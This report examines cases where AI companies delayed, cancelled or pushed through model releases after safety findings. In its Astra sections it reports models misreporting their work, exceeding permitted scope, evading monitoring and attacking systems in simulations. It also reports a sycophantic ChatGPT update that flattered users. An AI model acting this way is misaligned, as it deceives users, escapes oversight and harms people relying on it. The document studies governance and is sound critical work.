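Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026 but kept it from general release, mainly because it was so good at cybersecurity work, including attacks. In the model's system card, Anthropic attributes the decision to a large increase in capabilities over Claude Opus 4.6, its previous best model. Anthropic gave a limited set of partners access to the new model for defensive work under a programme called Project Glasswing.

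Anthropic wrote in the system card that its decision to limit the model's release "does not stem from" the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Readers argued over this passage on the forum LessWrong, under a post called *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*. On one reading, the policy had failed as a check on releases, because nothing in it stopped the release of a model that Anthropic thought too dangerous to sell. One commenter found this too pessimistic and suggested that Anthropic was simply handling a specific threat with a limited release.

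Both readings could be right. Anthropic seems to have noticed a danger that its policy didn't cover and dealt with it sensibly. But a red team with a similar finding about the next model would have had no rule to cite, and would have had to hope that the executives reached the same judgement.

The policy required Anthropic to publish an analysis of the new model's risks, because the company accepted that Mythos Preview was significantly more capable than the models in its last Risk Report. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, a critical post, argues that the company missed the deadline. The dispute is over when the model was deployed. Anthropic appears to count the April 7 announcement as the deployment, but partners in a limited release can have a model before it is announced.

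Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the public. It released a safer version of Mythos in June, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By then it had trained a newer, more capable model, which it offered in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, with safeguards that blocked high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 had the relevant safeguards lifted and went to a small number of trusted partners. The wait lasted about two months and ended because Anthropic had a way to block the dangerous abilities, which had grown in the meantime.

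### The Astra slowdown

On the night of August 6, 2026, OpenAI concluded from expert assessments and several days of tests that it couldn't rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI announced this the next day. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements, and planned to have government agencies and some AI safety organisations test the model.

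On August 18, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. In this form of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

The order of events suggests that the Hugging Face incident, rather than the tests of Astra, led to the two-week pause. In its August announcement, OpenAI cited both the evidence about Astra and the incident as reasons for slowing down. On September 1, it wrote that the two-week pause had followed the incident. The Astra finding more clearly explains the pause in work on Astra itself, and perhaps part of the longer hold on the largest run. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI also told reporters its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction" to the incident specifically,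 which makes the explanation less clear.

This case comes closest to a written rule stopping development. The Preparedness Framework's Critical rule requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified safeguards, but OpenAI slowed down before it was sure that the rule applied.

OpenAI never stopped development completely. It continued smaller training runs under tighter controls, and restarted the large run on August 28, four days before it told the public that Astra had reached Critical. This didn't clearly violate the rule, because the company had been specifying safeguards for three weeks. But the rule left a lot to OpenAI, which decided what counted as a halt, wrote the standard for ending it, and judged whether it had met that standard.

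Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the delay possibly the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model because of cyber concerns. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview over similar concerns four months earlier, so the description holds only if slowing a model's development is different from withholding a finished one. Fortune described the delay as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development in response to safety concerns.

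### Why OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra

More testing confirmed the suspicion. In expert-led assessments, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI rated the model Critical and released it two days later, on September 3, as GPT-6 Astra.

The company argued that its safeguards now sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, both from malicious users getting the model to help with an attack and from the model taking harmful actions that nobody authorised.

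OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also kept filters around the model and at first limited the most advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. These safeguards matter because a malicious user who made ten independent attempts against the model alone, each with an 8.5% chance of success, would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once.

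To test for unauthorised actions, OpenAI gave both models very hard tasks and a chance to attack surrounding systems instead. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried to attack in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol.

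Much of this evidence compares Astra with Sol, and scoring better than Sol doesn't establish that Astra is safe enough. Astra is more capable, so each failure could do more damage. If a model misbehaves half as often but does three times as much harm each time, the expected harm rises by 50%. OpenAI also disclosed that Astra had more control than Sol over what its written reasoning revealed, and could sometimes evade monitoring when testers told it to. OpenAI was right to publish this, but Astra's ability to evade monitoring weakens one of the safeguards that the case for release depends on.

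OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to vetted organisations first, and paying customers were due to get it "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The vetted organisations might find an obvious fault in a few days, but probably not one that appears only after weeks of use.

On September 28, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models (Jackson, 2026, "Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call", *Transformer*). The model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, which might make the result less worrying. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment red team, was still concerned because the model's reasoning was uncertain and it attacked some targets it had stated were real.

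OpenAI and the institute used different tests, so both results may be accurate. But OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date, a claim that would have been harder to make if the company had chosen different tests.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On the day of the institute's report, 25 days after GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI announced that it wouldn't release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had aimed to launch in October. The new model wrote better than earlier ones and was better at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that it was worse than its predecessor at being honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. She said it was also worse at staying within what OpenAI calls its "scope authorization". It went ahead without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools and services when that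 might be unsafe.

The second fault is closely related to the model's main selling point, its persistence. An agent is more useful if it keeps trying when something gets in its way, but sometimes the obstacle is there to stop it. An agent that can't open a file might look for another copy or use someone else's password. According to Beaumont, Jain said that the model had become more persistent, that OpenAI needed to balance this against unauthorised behaviour, and that this version "didn't quite meet the bar". The dishonesty makes overstepping worse, because a user who gets a false account of the work may not discover unauthorised actions in time to undo them.

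This is the clearest recent example of testers' concerns stopping a launch. OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns during internal testing, and the company gave up a model it had expected to sell within weeks. OpenAI doesn't seem to have said who made the final decision or whether the Safety Advisory Group gave a recommendation.

It is also unclear whether a written rule required the decision. Deception isn't one of the three areas the Preparedness Framework tracks. The framework does require protection against harmful actions by a model with dangerous cyber abilities, so the tendency to overstep might have fallen under that requirement. But Jain spoke of a bar and didn't cite a clause. The decision fits better with OpenAI's promise, made after the sycophancy episode in 2025, to let bad behaviour block a launch.

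Outside experts mostly welcomed the decision but disliked how OpenAI reached it. Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collected several responses. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, found it odd that anyone debated the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Baronchelli also warned that tests of a single agent can't always predict how agents behave in groups, and that the published information didn't show how likely this model was to cause harm.

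Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, called it great news but wanted independent oversight and a way to find out how companies make such decisions. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield was less impressed and said that "the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see".

Barez also pointed out that if a company trains a model to do better on the tests that exposed a fault, the scores will improve whether or not the underlying problem has gone away. According to Jackson, OpenAI planned to build later GPT-6 versions on the same base model, so the cancellation covered only one version. *GPT-6 Astra*, a LessWrong commentary on that model's system card, had already raised concerns about how quickly OpenAI could produce successors. If most of the training for a version like 6.1 takes about a week, a two-week pause doesn't slow progress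 much.

OpenAI did release two other models in the 6.1 series, Sol and Terra (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*). The next Astra model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on November 17, 50 days after the cancellation. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) describes a broad launch, with subscribers and outside developers getting access on the same day.

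OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra rather than wait for a less dangerous model. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that the company rated the model Critical for cybersecurity and High in the other two areas of its framework. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reports that OpenAI added stricter cyber safeguards and expected them to interfere with some legitimate security research.

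Those safeguards mainly deal with misuse, but the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra were dishonesty and overstepping. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes an evaluation called "Blocker Deception", so the company tested the new model for at least one kind of dishonesty. The most convincing evidence of a repair would be scores for GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra on the same two sets of tests, and results from new tests not used in training.

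Early users of the 6.2 models complained that they got stuck in unproductive loops and marked tasks as finished too soon. Keverenge reports that OpenAI thought some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements. That may be a fair defence of the product, but it raises the question of whether OpenAI repeated its safety tests after those changes.

### ChatGPT's "adult mode"

ChatGPT's "adult mode" was a feature rather than a whole model, and the harm in question was well outside the frameworks for catastrophic risk. Sam Altman announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would offer erotic content to adults. OpenAI first planned to release the feature in December 2025, and then in the first quarter of 2026. It postponed the feature twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026, according to TNW's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).

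Much of the account of why OpenAI halted ChatGPT's adult mode comes from anonymous sources who spoke to the Financial Times, according to heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode*. Employees and investors objected to the feature. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts adult mode as advisors, investors and employees raise red flags* reports that OpenAI's wellbeing advisory board had already opposed it unanimously, and that one member feared a "sexy suicide coach".

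OpenAI's system for estimating age also misclassified minors as adults in about 12% of cases. At that rate, it would treat about 12 million of the roughly 100 million weekly users under 18 as adults. OpenAI could reduce these errors by having the system classify more users as minors, but it would then misclassify more adults, who were already complaining about being treated as children.

The advisers unanimously opposed the launch but had no power to block it, and OpenAI apparently kept working on the feature after hearing from them. No known rule required the company to stop. Commercial reasons may have mattered as much as safety in the decision to pause it. OpenAI shut down its video app, Sora, in the same week and wanted to concentrate on its main products. Particle.news' *OpenAI Puts ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ on Hold Indefinitely* summarises the company's explanation, which gave priority to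 core upgrades but also cited unresolved safety concerns and the need to protect minors. OpenAI had postponed the feature without a new date and had discussed cancelling it. It planned to continue internal tests and wait for research on the long-term effects of sexual chats and emotional attachment.

### Working gates or discretion and publicity

| Case | Finding | Did a written rule require it? | How long | What came later |
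|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Convincing text that people could misuse | No | Nine months | The same model, in stages |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Strong cyber abilities | No, according to Anthropic | About two months | A newer model, with some abilities blocked for the public |
| Astra slowdown | Possible Critical cyber ability | Partly | Two weeks for some training, longer for the largest run | GPT-6 Astra |
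| GPT-6.1 Astra | Dishonesty and overstepping | None cited | Never released | GPT-6.2 Astra, after 50 days |
| "Adult mode" | Minors passing as adults, and objections from advisers | None known | Indefinite | No launch date |

Four of these cases give some reason for optimism, because in each a company gave up or postponed something in 2026 that it could have sold. In August, OpenAI went from a worrying result to a public announcement overnight, whereas NASA's warnings about the O-rings took years to reach senior managers and were weakened along the way. These decisions also had commercial costs. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra the day before its annual developer conference, and Jackson noticed users promising to switch to Anthropic.

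Sceptics reply that a gate should stop a release even if the company's leaders want to go ahead. In each of these cases the leaders agreed to stop, at least in public, so none of them shows whether a gate can overrule them. In August, TNW's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* made a similar complaint about Astra, that OpenAI was asking the world to trust it to slow down on its own, with no referee.

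Publicity is a plausible motive in some cases, since a company that calls its model too good at hacking to release also advertises the model's ability. OpenAI gave the August news about Astra to Axios first, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed. Publicity is a much less plausible motive in the case of GPT-6.1 Astra, because few customers want an assistant that misreports its own work, and Jackson saw signs that investors were reacting badly to talk about safety. A company that wants publicity can also be right about the danger.

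Informed discretion seems to fit the record best. Test results clearly influenced what the companies did, especially with GPT-6.1 Astra, but the written rules rarely determined the outcome. Companies using discretion can be stricter than their rules, as with Mythos Preview, or more lenient. Outsiders would have trouble noticing leniency, because a company that releases a model despite its testers' doubts has no reason to announce those doubts. The five publicised cases therefore can't show how often a serious finding leads to a halt.

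OpenAI could make its next decision easier to judge by publishing, before it tests a model, a limit on how often the model can misreport its actions or exceed its permissions. Readers could then compare a cancelled model and its replacement against the same limit. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published one for GPT-6.1 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

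## Findings overruled under schedule pressure

When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, its testers' concerns prevailed. In other cases, staff say managers released a product despite a warning, or before anyone had time to produce one. People often describe both as the company "overruling" its testers, which obscures how different the two failures are.

Strictly, managers overrule a finding only if they know about it before the release and go ahead without the change or delay that the testers wanted. In practice, the word covers four situations:

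| Kind of finding | What happened | Evidence needed to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | Testing was so short that nobody made the finding before release | The date of the finding, and a reason to think more time would have exposed the fault |
| Lost | Somebody made the finding, but it never reached the person who decided | The original report, and a record of what the decision-maker saw |
| Outweighed | The decision-maker heard the finding and thought other things mattered more | A record of what the decision-maker heard, and when |
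| Deferred | The decision-maker accepted the finding and released on a promise to fix it later | The promise, ideally with a date and an owner |

An outweighed finding fits the strict definition of "overruled". A deferred one fits only if the testers wanted the repair before release. Missed and lost findings don't fit, because nobody decided against them. One finding can belong to two kinds, as on the night before Challenger's launch, when Thiokol's managers set aside their engineers' objection and NASA's senior managers never heard of it.

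A company that misses findings needs more testing, but more testing won't help with a finding that an executive has already heard and rejected.

### GPT-4o's week of testing

In July 2024, the Washington Post described how OpenAI had tested GPT-4o before releasing it that May. The model was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework. Company leaders had already set the launch date, and OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. Three people familiar with the work said that some safety staff felt pressured to rush the tests for catastrophic risks, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." Testers fitted the tests into a single week, despite complaints from employees.

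A member of the Preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, agreed that the tests took a week and the timing was "squeezed", but said a week was enough to complete them. He had expected the problem, and in April he and the company's leaders, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team also held rehearsals, booked human evaluators in several cities, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to study the results.

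The fallback plan makes the party look less damning, since OpenAI expected to launch something that day whatever the tests found. It was also a sensible way to protect testers from deadline pressure, because after a bad result the company could still have launched a weaker model. But the plan could help only with faults that testers found in time, and it gave them no extra time to look.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said the company had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work and would allow more time in future.

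In *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI*, Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024) gave a harsher account, also from anonymous sources. Safety teams had nine days and worked more than 20 hours a day to finish testing. They pleaded with Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed earlier launches for them over commercial teams' objections, but this time she told them the date couldn't change. OpenAI wanted to launch before announcements Google had planned for the next day. By the launch, staff hadn't entirely finished or verified the tests, though their preliminary assessment was that the model was safe.

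According to one source, a safety researcher told colleagues after GPT-4o launched that the model might present a high risk of persuasion, a risk level that would have barred its release under OpenAI's rules at the time.

OpenAI replied that the higher ratings came from a flaw in the later tests and that the correct rating was medium. It added that hundreds of millions of people had used the model safely. The argument from safe use is weak because people who have been talked into a false belief usually don't know it, so they don't report it. The claim about flawed tests could well be right, but outsiders can't check it without the disputed results.

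The persuasion result was a missed finding only if the researcher was right and OpenAI was wrong. Murati turned down the safety teams' request for time, but they hadn't yet found a fault, so even on the harshest account she did not, strictly speaking, overrule a finding. The outside red team kept working until late June, about six weeks after the text version came out, so anything it found about that version in those weeks came too late to affect the launch.

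### Objections to o1

Four months after GPT-4o, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason through harder problems. According to Kahn and colleagues, some staff thought o1 was too inconsistent and not safe enough to release, and many teams under Murati were convinced it wasn't ready. A source said that Sam Altman pushed for a quick launch, largely to impress potential investors, and that the company overruled the objections. The team that refines a model after its main training normally finishes before release, but it was still working on o1 afterward.

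OpenAI answered with a statement from Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, two members of the board's safety committee. They said the release demonstrated rigorous evaluations and safeguards and that OpenAI had delivered the model safely.

The objections appear to have been outweighed and some of the work deferred, but the evidence is thin. None of the sources described a specific dangerous result, and a complaint that a model isn't ready could be about quality rather than safety. In the board committee's statement, Kolter and Nakasone stood by the release but didn't say whether they had heard the objections beforehand.

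### Why the numbers won in April 2025

OpenAI has admitted that it released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 even though expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. The updated model flattered users.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reconstructed the decision for the New York Times from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had built many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, in which some users get a new version while others keep the old one. A version known internally as HH won. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back the next day.

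The last check was what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which people who know the model well talk to it and judge how it behaves. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought that HH did too much to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly, but OpenAI launched it anyway.

OpenAI's decision-makers had several favourable measurements and only a few testers' unfavourable impressions to weigh against them. They had no test for sycophancy, so the testers had no score to support their concerns. OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance but hadn't yet made that research part of its launch process. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

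The A/B test was also weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings when training the update. This taught the model to give answers that people like, and people often like flattery. OpenAI then used the same kind of ratings as part of the A/B test. A model trained to please users was bound to do well on such a test, so the good result was little evidence about whether its behaviour was good for them. The testers' impressions were the only evidence that didn't depend on users' approval or on tests designed for other problems.

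Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks. OpenAI's own account supports this. The company says it considered withholding the update solely because of the testers' doubts, but launched it because the users who tried it had responded well. This is the best documented case at OpenAI of a finding that was considered and outweighed.

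Accounts still differ on what the testers reported. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If both accounts are accurate, the specific concern about sycophancy may have been lost between the team's discussion and the launch decision. Executives would find a warning that the model flatters people much harder to dismiss than a report that it feels off.

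Neither account mentions a deadline. The pressure seems to have come from growth, since the share of users returning each day or week had become an important measure of success by then. Another month for OpenAI's testers might not have changed the decision, because HH would still have had better numbers than the alternatives.

### The rollback and the fault that remained

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night staff changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

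That version, known as GG, had the same fault to a lesser degree. Altman had written publicly that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. Hundreds of millions of people a day were using GG again, and OpenAI didn't replace it with a less flattering default model until it released GPT-5 in August.

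The return to GG attracted much less attention than HH, but it is the clearest example here of a deferred finding. OpenAI knew about the fault, decided the improvements were worth keeping, and kept the model in use while it worked on a fix. It doesn't seem to have set a public date for the fix or a level of harm at which it would have withdrawn GG too.

The delay may have mattered a great deal. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three who died. These cases are a reason for companies to treat a flattering chatbot as more than an annoyance, but they don't show how much harm either version caused. HH was available for only a few days, and some of the people might have had a crisis anyway.

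OpenAI later promised to let a tester's judgement block a launch. Under that rule, the Model Behavior team's doubts about HH could have been enough to stop its release. The company also planned to add tests for sycophancy and to let volunteers try some updates early.

In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told all employees that OpenAI was facing its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A manager with that target would have a reason to argue against the next vague warning, so the new rule's effectiveness depends on who decides whether a warning is serious.

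### From months of testing to days

Two weeks before the sycophantic update, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it gave people to test its models. Eight people familiar with the work said that staff and outside groups had recently had only days (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, some had less than a week, whereas testers had six months for GPT-4. One current tester called the change reckless and thought better models required more caution.

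According to The Decoder, OpenAI said in its defence that automated tests had made the work more efficient, and Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, thought the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Suppose a team takes 30 days on average to find a serious fault, with the same chance of finding it each day. The team would almost certainly find the fault in six months, but would have only about a 21% chance of finding it in a week. Automation that made the team five times as fast would raise the one-week chance to about 69%. To search as much in a week as it originally could in six months, the team would have to work about 26 times as fast.

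Software can test for some faults quickly, since a computer can try a million variations of a known attack overnight. It helps less with new kinds of fault. OpenAI's automated tests produced many scores for HH, but none measured sycophancy. Human testers need time to become curious about an odd answer and follow it up.

Testers also complained that OpenAI sometimes tested checkpoints, or intermediate versions of a model, and then kept developing the model before release. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the finished models. Even if they were, small changes in training can have surprising effects. OpenAI found that each of the changes behind HH had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have produced the sycophancy. A company that relies on tests of a checkpoint should at least repeat the most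 important ones on the final version.

The Financial Times report describes conditions in which testers are likely to miss findings, but nobody has publicly identified a particular fault that testers missed because of the shorter tests. Its figures date from April 2025, and no comparable ones seem to have appeared since. In 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 days after concluding that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber abilities in the model. That period isn't directly comparable with the report's figures, because the company spent part of it building safeguards. OpenAI could settle the question by listing in each system card when testers first got the final version and when it decided to release the model.

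### Meta's chatbots and minors

The best evidence from another company comes from a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general, alleging that Meta had failed to stop sexual material and propositions from reaching children on Facebook and Instagram. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) described internal documents from the case that became public on January 26, 2026. According to the documents, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, approved giving minors access to AI companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions.

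Zuckerberg thought Meta should be "less restrictive than proposed" and let adults have racier conversations about sex, according to a summary of a February 20, 2024 meeting described in LexisNexis's copy of the Reuters report. The following month, an employee wrote that staff had pushed hard for parental controls that could turn the chatbots off. The leaders of Meta's generative AI group had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision, according to the message as quoted in Aaj News' *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says*.

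Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents didn't support the state's case. He said they clearly showed Zuckerberg directing that younger users shouldn't have access to explicit chatbots and that adults shouldn't be able to create romantic characters under 18.

Both sides could be right about what the documents contain. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* reports that Zuckerberg opposed explicit conversations with minors but also rejected parental controls. A ban on explicit conversations works only if the chatbot reliably follows it. Parental controls would have protected children when it didn't, so the warning from safety staff was a reason to have both.

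The proposal for parental controls was probably considered but outweighed by other concerns. The written messages are better evidence than the memories of anonymous staff because they date from the time of the decision, but they are second-hand, since the employee was relaying what other managers had said about Zuckerberg. They also concern a proposed safeguard, and it isn't clear whether formal red-teaming prompted it. The recorded reasons were choice and opposition to censorship, and did not include a launch date.

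New Mexico later won a jury trial against Meta under the state's consumer protection law, according to Bloomberg Law's *New Mexico AG Slams Meta’s Threat to Exit Over Age Verification* (2026). The verdict supports its wider complaint about the platform, but doesn't establish who rejected the parental controls or why.

### David Robinson's resignation

The most recent complaint about pace came from David Robinson, who explained his resignation from OpenAI in an essay for The Atlantic on October 3, 2026. He had spent three and a half years at the company and led the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He had also led the drafting of OpenAI's current safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, according to the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026).

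Robinson thought the main problem was OpenAI's culture, not a missing rule. He praised his former colleagues but wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking enough care (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where slow planning and layers of backup keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster.

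Robinson's objection applies even if nobody overrules a tester. OpenAI releases a model, looks for problems and improves its safeguards in response, which it calls iterative deployment. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) relays his argument that this method guarantees periodic failures, and that the failures get bigger as the systems become more capable. The sycophantic update fits the first half of the argument, since OpenAI fixed it within days but only after users had discovered the fault. A fix after the first failure might be too late for a model that can carry out cyberattacks.

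OpenAI said it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring of models in use. It also said it was ensuring that its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage. These measures are useful, but they don't address the complaint that there is too little time between launches.

The same week, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which is some evidence against Robinson's account, since a company that always put the launch first wouldn't have done that. But OpenAI could still have rushed many other launches, and Robinson had seen 12 from the inside.

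Some people online argued that employees who leave AI companies for reasons of conscience should disclose how much stock they hold and have sold. That is reasonable, although a former employee who still owns shares has a financial reason to keep quiet. A bigger limitation is that the reported complaint is about the general pace of work. It doesn't identify a tester's finding that a manager rejected, so it doesn't fit any of the four categories.

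### Which disputes become public

Sorting the cases by how they became known shows how much the evidence depends on leaks and conflict:

| Case | Kind of finding | Strength of the evidence | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and persuasion, 2024 | Missed, if the later result was right | Weak | Anonymous staff |
| o1, 2024 | Outweighed, and perhaps partly deferred | Weak | Anonymous staff |
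| HH update, April 2025 | Outweighed | Strong | Users' complaints, then OpenAI's own account |
| Return to GG, April 2025 | Deferred | Fairly strong | Altman's post and interviews with staff |
| Shorter tests, 2025 | Possibly missed | No particular finding known | Anonymous staff |
| Meta's parental controls, 2024 | Outweighed | Fairly strong but second-hand | A lawsuit |
| Robinson's complaint, 2026 | None identified | Direct, but general | A resignation |

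Successes rarely become public in these ways. If a tester finds a fault and an executive delays the launch for two weeks while engineers repair it, nobody has much reason to call a reporter. Murati's earlier delays, for example, came up only in passing, in an article about a launch she didn't delay.

Publicly known cases can badly overstate how often managers overrule testers. Suppose the two groups disagree about 100 launches. In 90 of them, the company repairs the fault or waits, and 2% of these disputes become public. In the other ten, managers overrule the testers, and half of these disputes become public. The public would hear of about two cases in which the company repaired the fault or waited, and five in which managers overruled the testers. Overrulings would make up nearly three-quarters of the known cases but only a tenth of all the disputes.

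Secrecy can also hide overrulings. Kahn and colleagues' sources asked for anonymity because they feared breaking nondisclosure agreements, and some of those interviewed by Hill and Valentino-DeVries feared for their jobs. Others in the same position probably said nothing. Departures can be hard to interpret too. CNN (2026) reported that OpenAI fired a safety executive who had opposed ChatGPT's "adult mode". The company said her dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

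Lost findings are probably the most underreported. The decision-maker doesn't know there was a warning, and the tester may assume that someone senior read it and disagreed. Neither has reason to think a finding went missing unless something goes wrong and an investigator compares what each of them knew, as happened after Challenger. The complaints about Microsoft's chatbot in India came to light only because users had posted them on a public forum. A red team's reports are normally confidential, so a similar failure inside a company could easily leave no public trace.

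## Channels for raising safety concerns

Testers need another way to reach the decision-maker when their warning never got there or when their manager read it and did nothing. Some AI companies have a concerns channel for these cases, which employees can also use to report a skipped test or an executive who misled a review body.

In the normal process, the people who handle a finding decide how serious it is and what to do about it. The people who run a concerns channel usually only check whether the right people saw the evidence and followed the company's rules. The channel is most useful when a finding never reached the people who should have seen it. If an executive heard the finding and thought other things mattered more, a complaint may achieve little unless the executive broke a rule.

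### Shane Jones and Microsoft's image generator

Shane Jones, a software engineering manager at Microsoft, spent months red-teaming the company's image generator Copilot Designer and the OpenAI model behind it, DALL-E 3. Jones warned Microsoft in December 2023 that Copilot Designer produced violent and sexual images, according to Windows Central.

Some of these images came from harmless prompts. WHDH reported that Jones wrote that the prompt "car accident" tended to produce some pictures that included a sexually objectified woman. Jones also complained that Microsoft was marketing the tool as safe, including for children.

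According to Fortune (2024), Microsoft first advised Jones to take the findings to OpenAI, and Jones did so. That December Jones also posted an open letter to OpenAI on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. By Jones's account, a manager then passed on a demand from Microsoft's legal team to delete the post, and Jones reluctantly complied. Jones later took the matter to the US Senate's Commerce Committee and Washington State's attorney general.

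In March 2024, Jones wrote to Microsoft's board and to Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission. Engadget's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter* describes the complaint to Khan. Jones had repeatedly urged Microsoft to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards, and Microsoft had refused. Jones now wanted the company to add disclosures to the tool.

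Most of this is Jones's account, but CNBC independently produced similar images with Copilot. Jones also told the Associated Press that ChatGPT's safeguards already addressed many of the problems, even though it used the same OpenAI model. If so, Microsoft could have reduced the harm with better filters, without waiting for OpenAI to retrain the model.

Sending Jones to OpenAI made sense for a fault in the model, but the missing filters were Microsoft's responsibility. According to Jones, Microsoft considered withdrawing the tool and decided against it. A concerns channel couldn't have forced a different decision, but it could have taken the finding to Microsoft's directors in December, three months before Jones wrote to them.

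### What a channel needs

Suppose that a week before the launch of the invented voice assistant, the product manager had closed the tester's report as a fluke. Whether a complaint would help depends on how the company designed its channel:

- More than one recipient. Otherwise the tester might have to complain to the product manager about the product manager.
- A recipient outside the release chain. The head of voice engineering is more senior but wants the same launch. Someone with no stake in the date has less reason to play the finding down.
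- Anonymity. A tester who fears losing a promotion may otherwise keep quiet. Anonymity protects less when only two people have heard the recordings, and investigators still need a way to ask the tester questions.
- Deadlines. If the company allows itself 30 days to respond, the tester may hear back more than three weeks after the launch.
- A written reply. The tester then knows whether somebody senior disagreed or nobody read the report, and an investigator can later check the reasons.
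- Direct access to the board. If the complaint is about the chief executive, everyone else in the company who might receive it works for the person it accuses.
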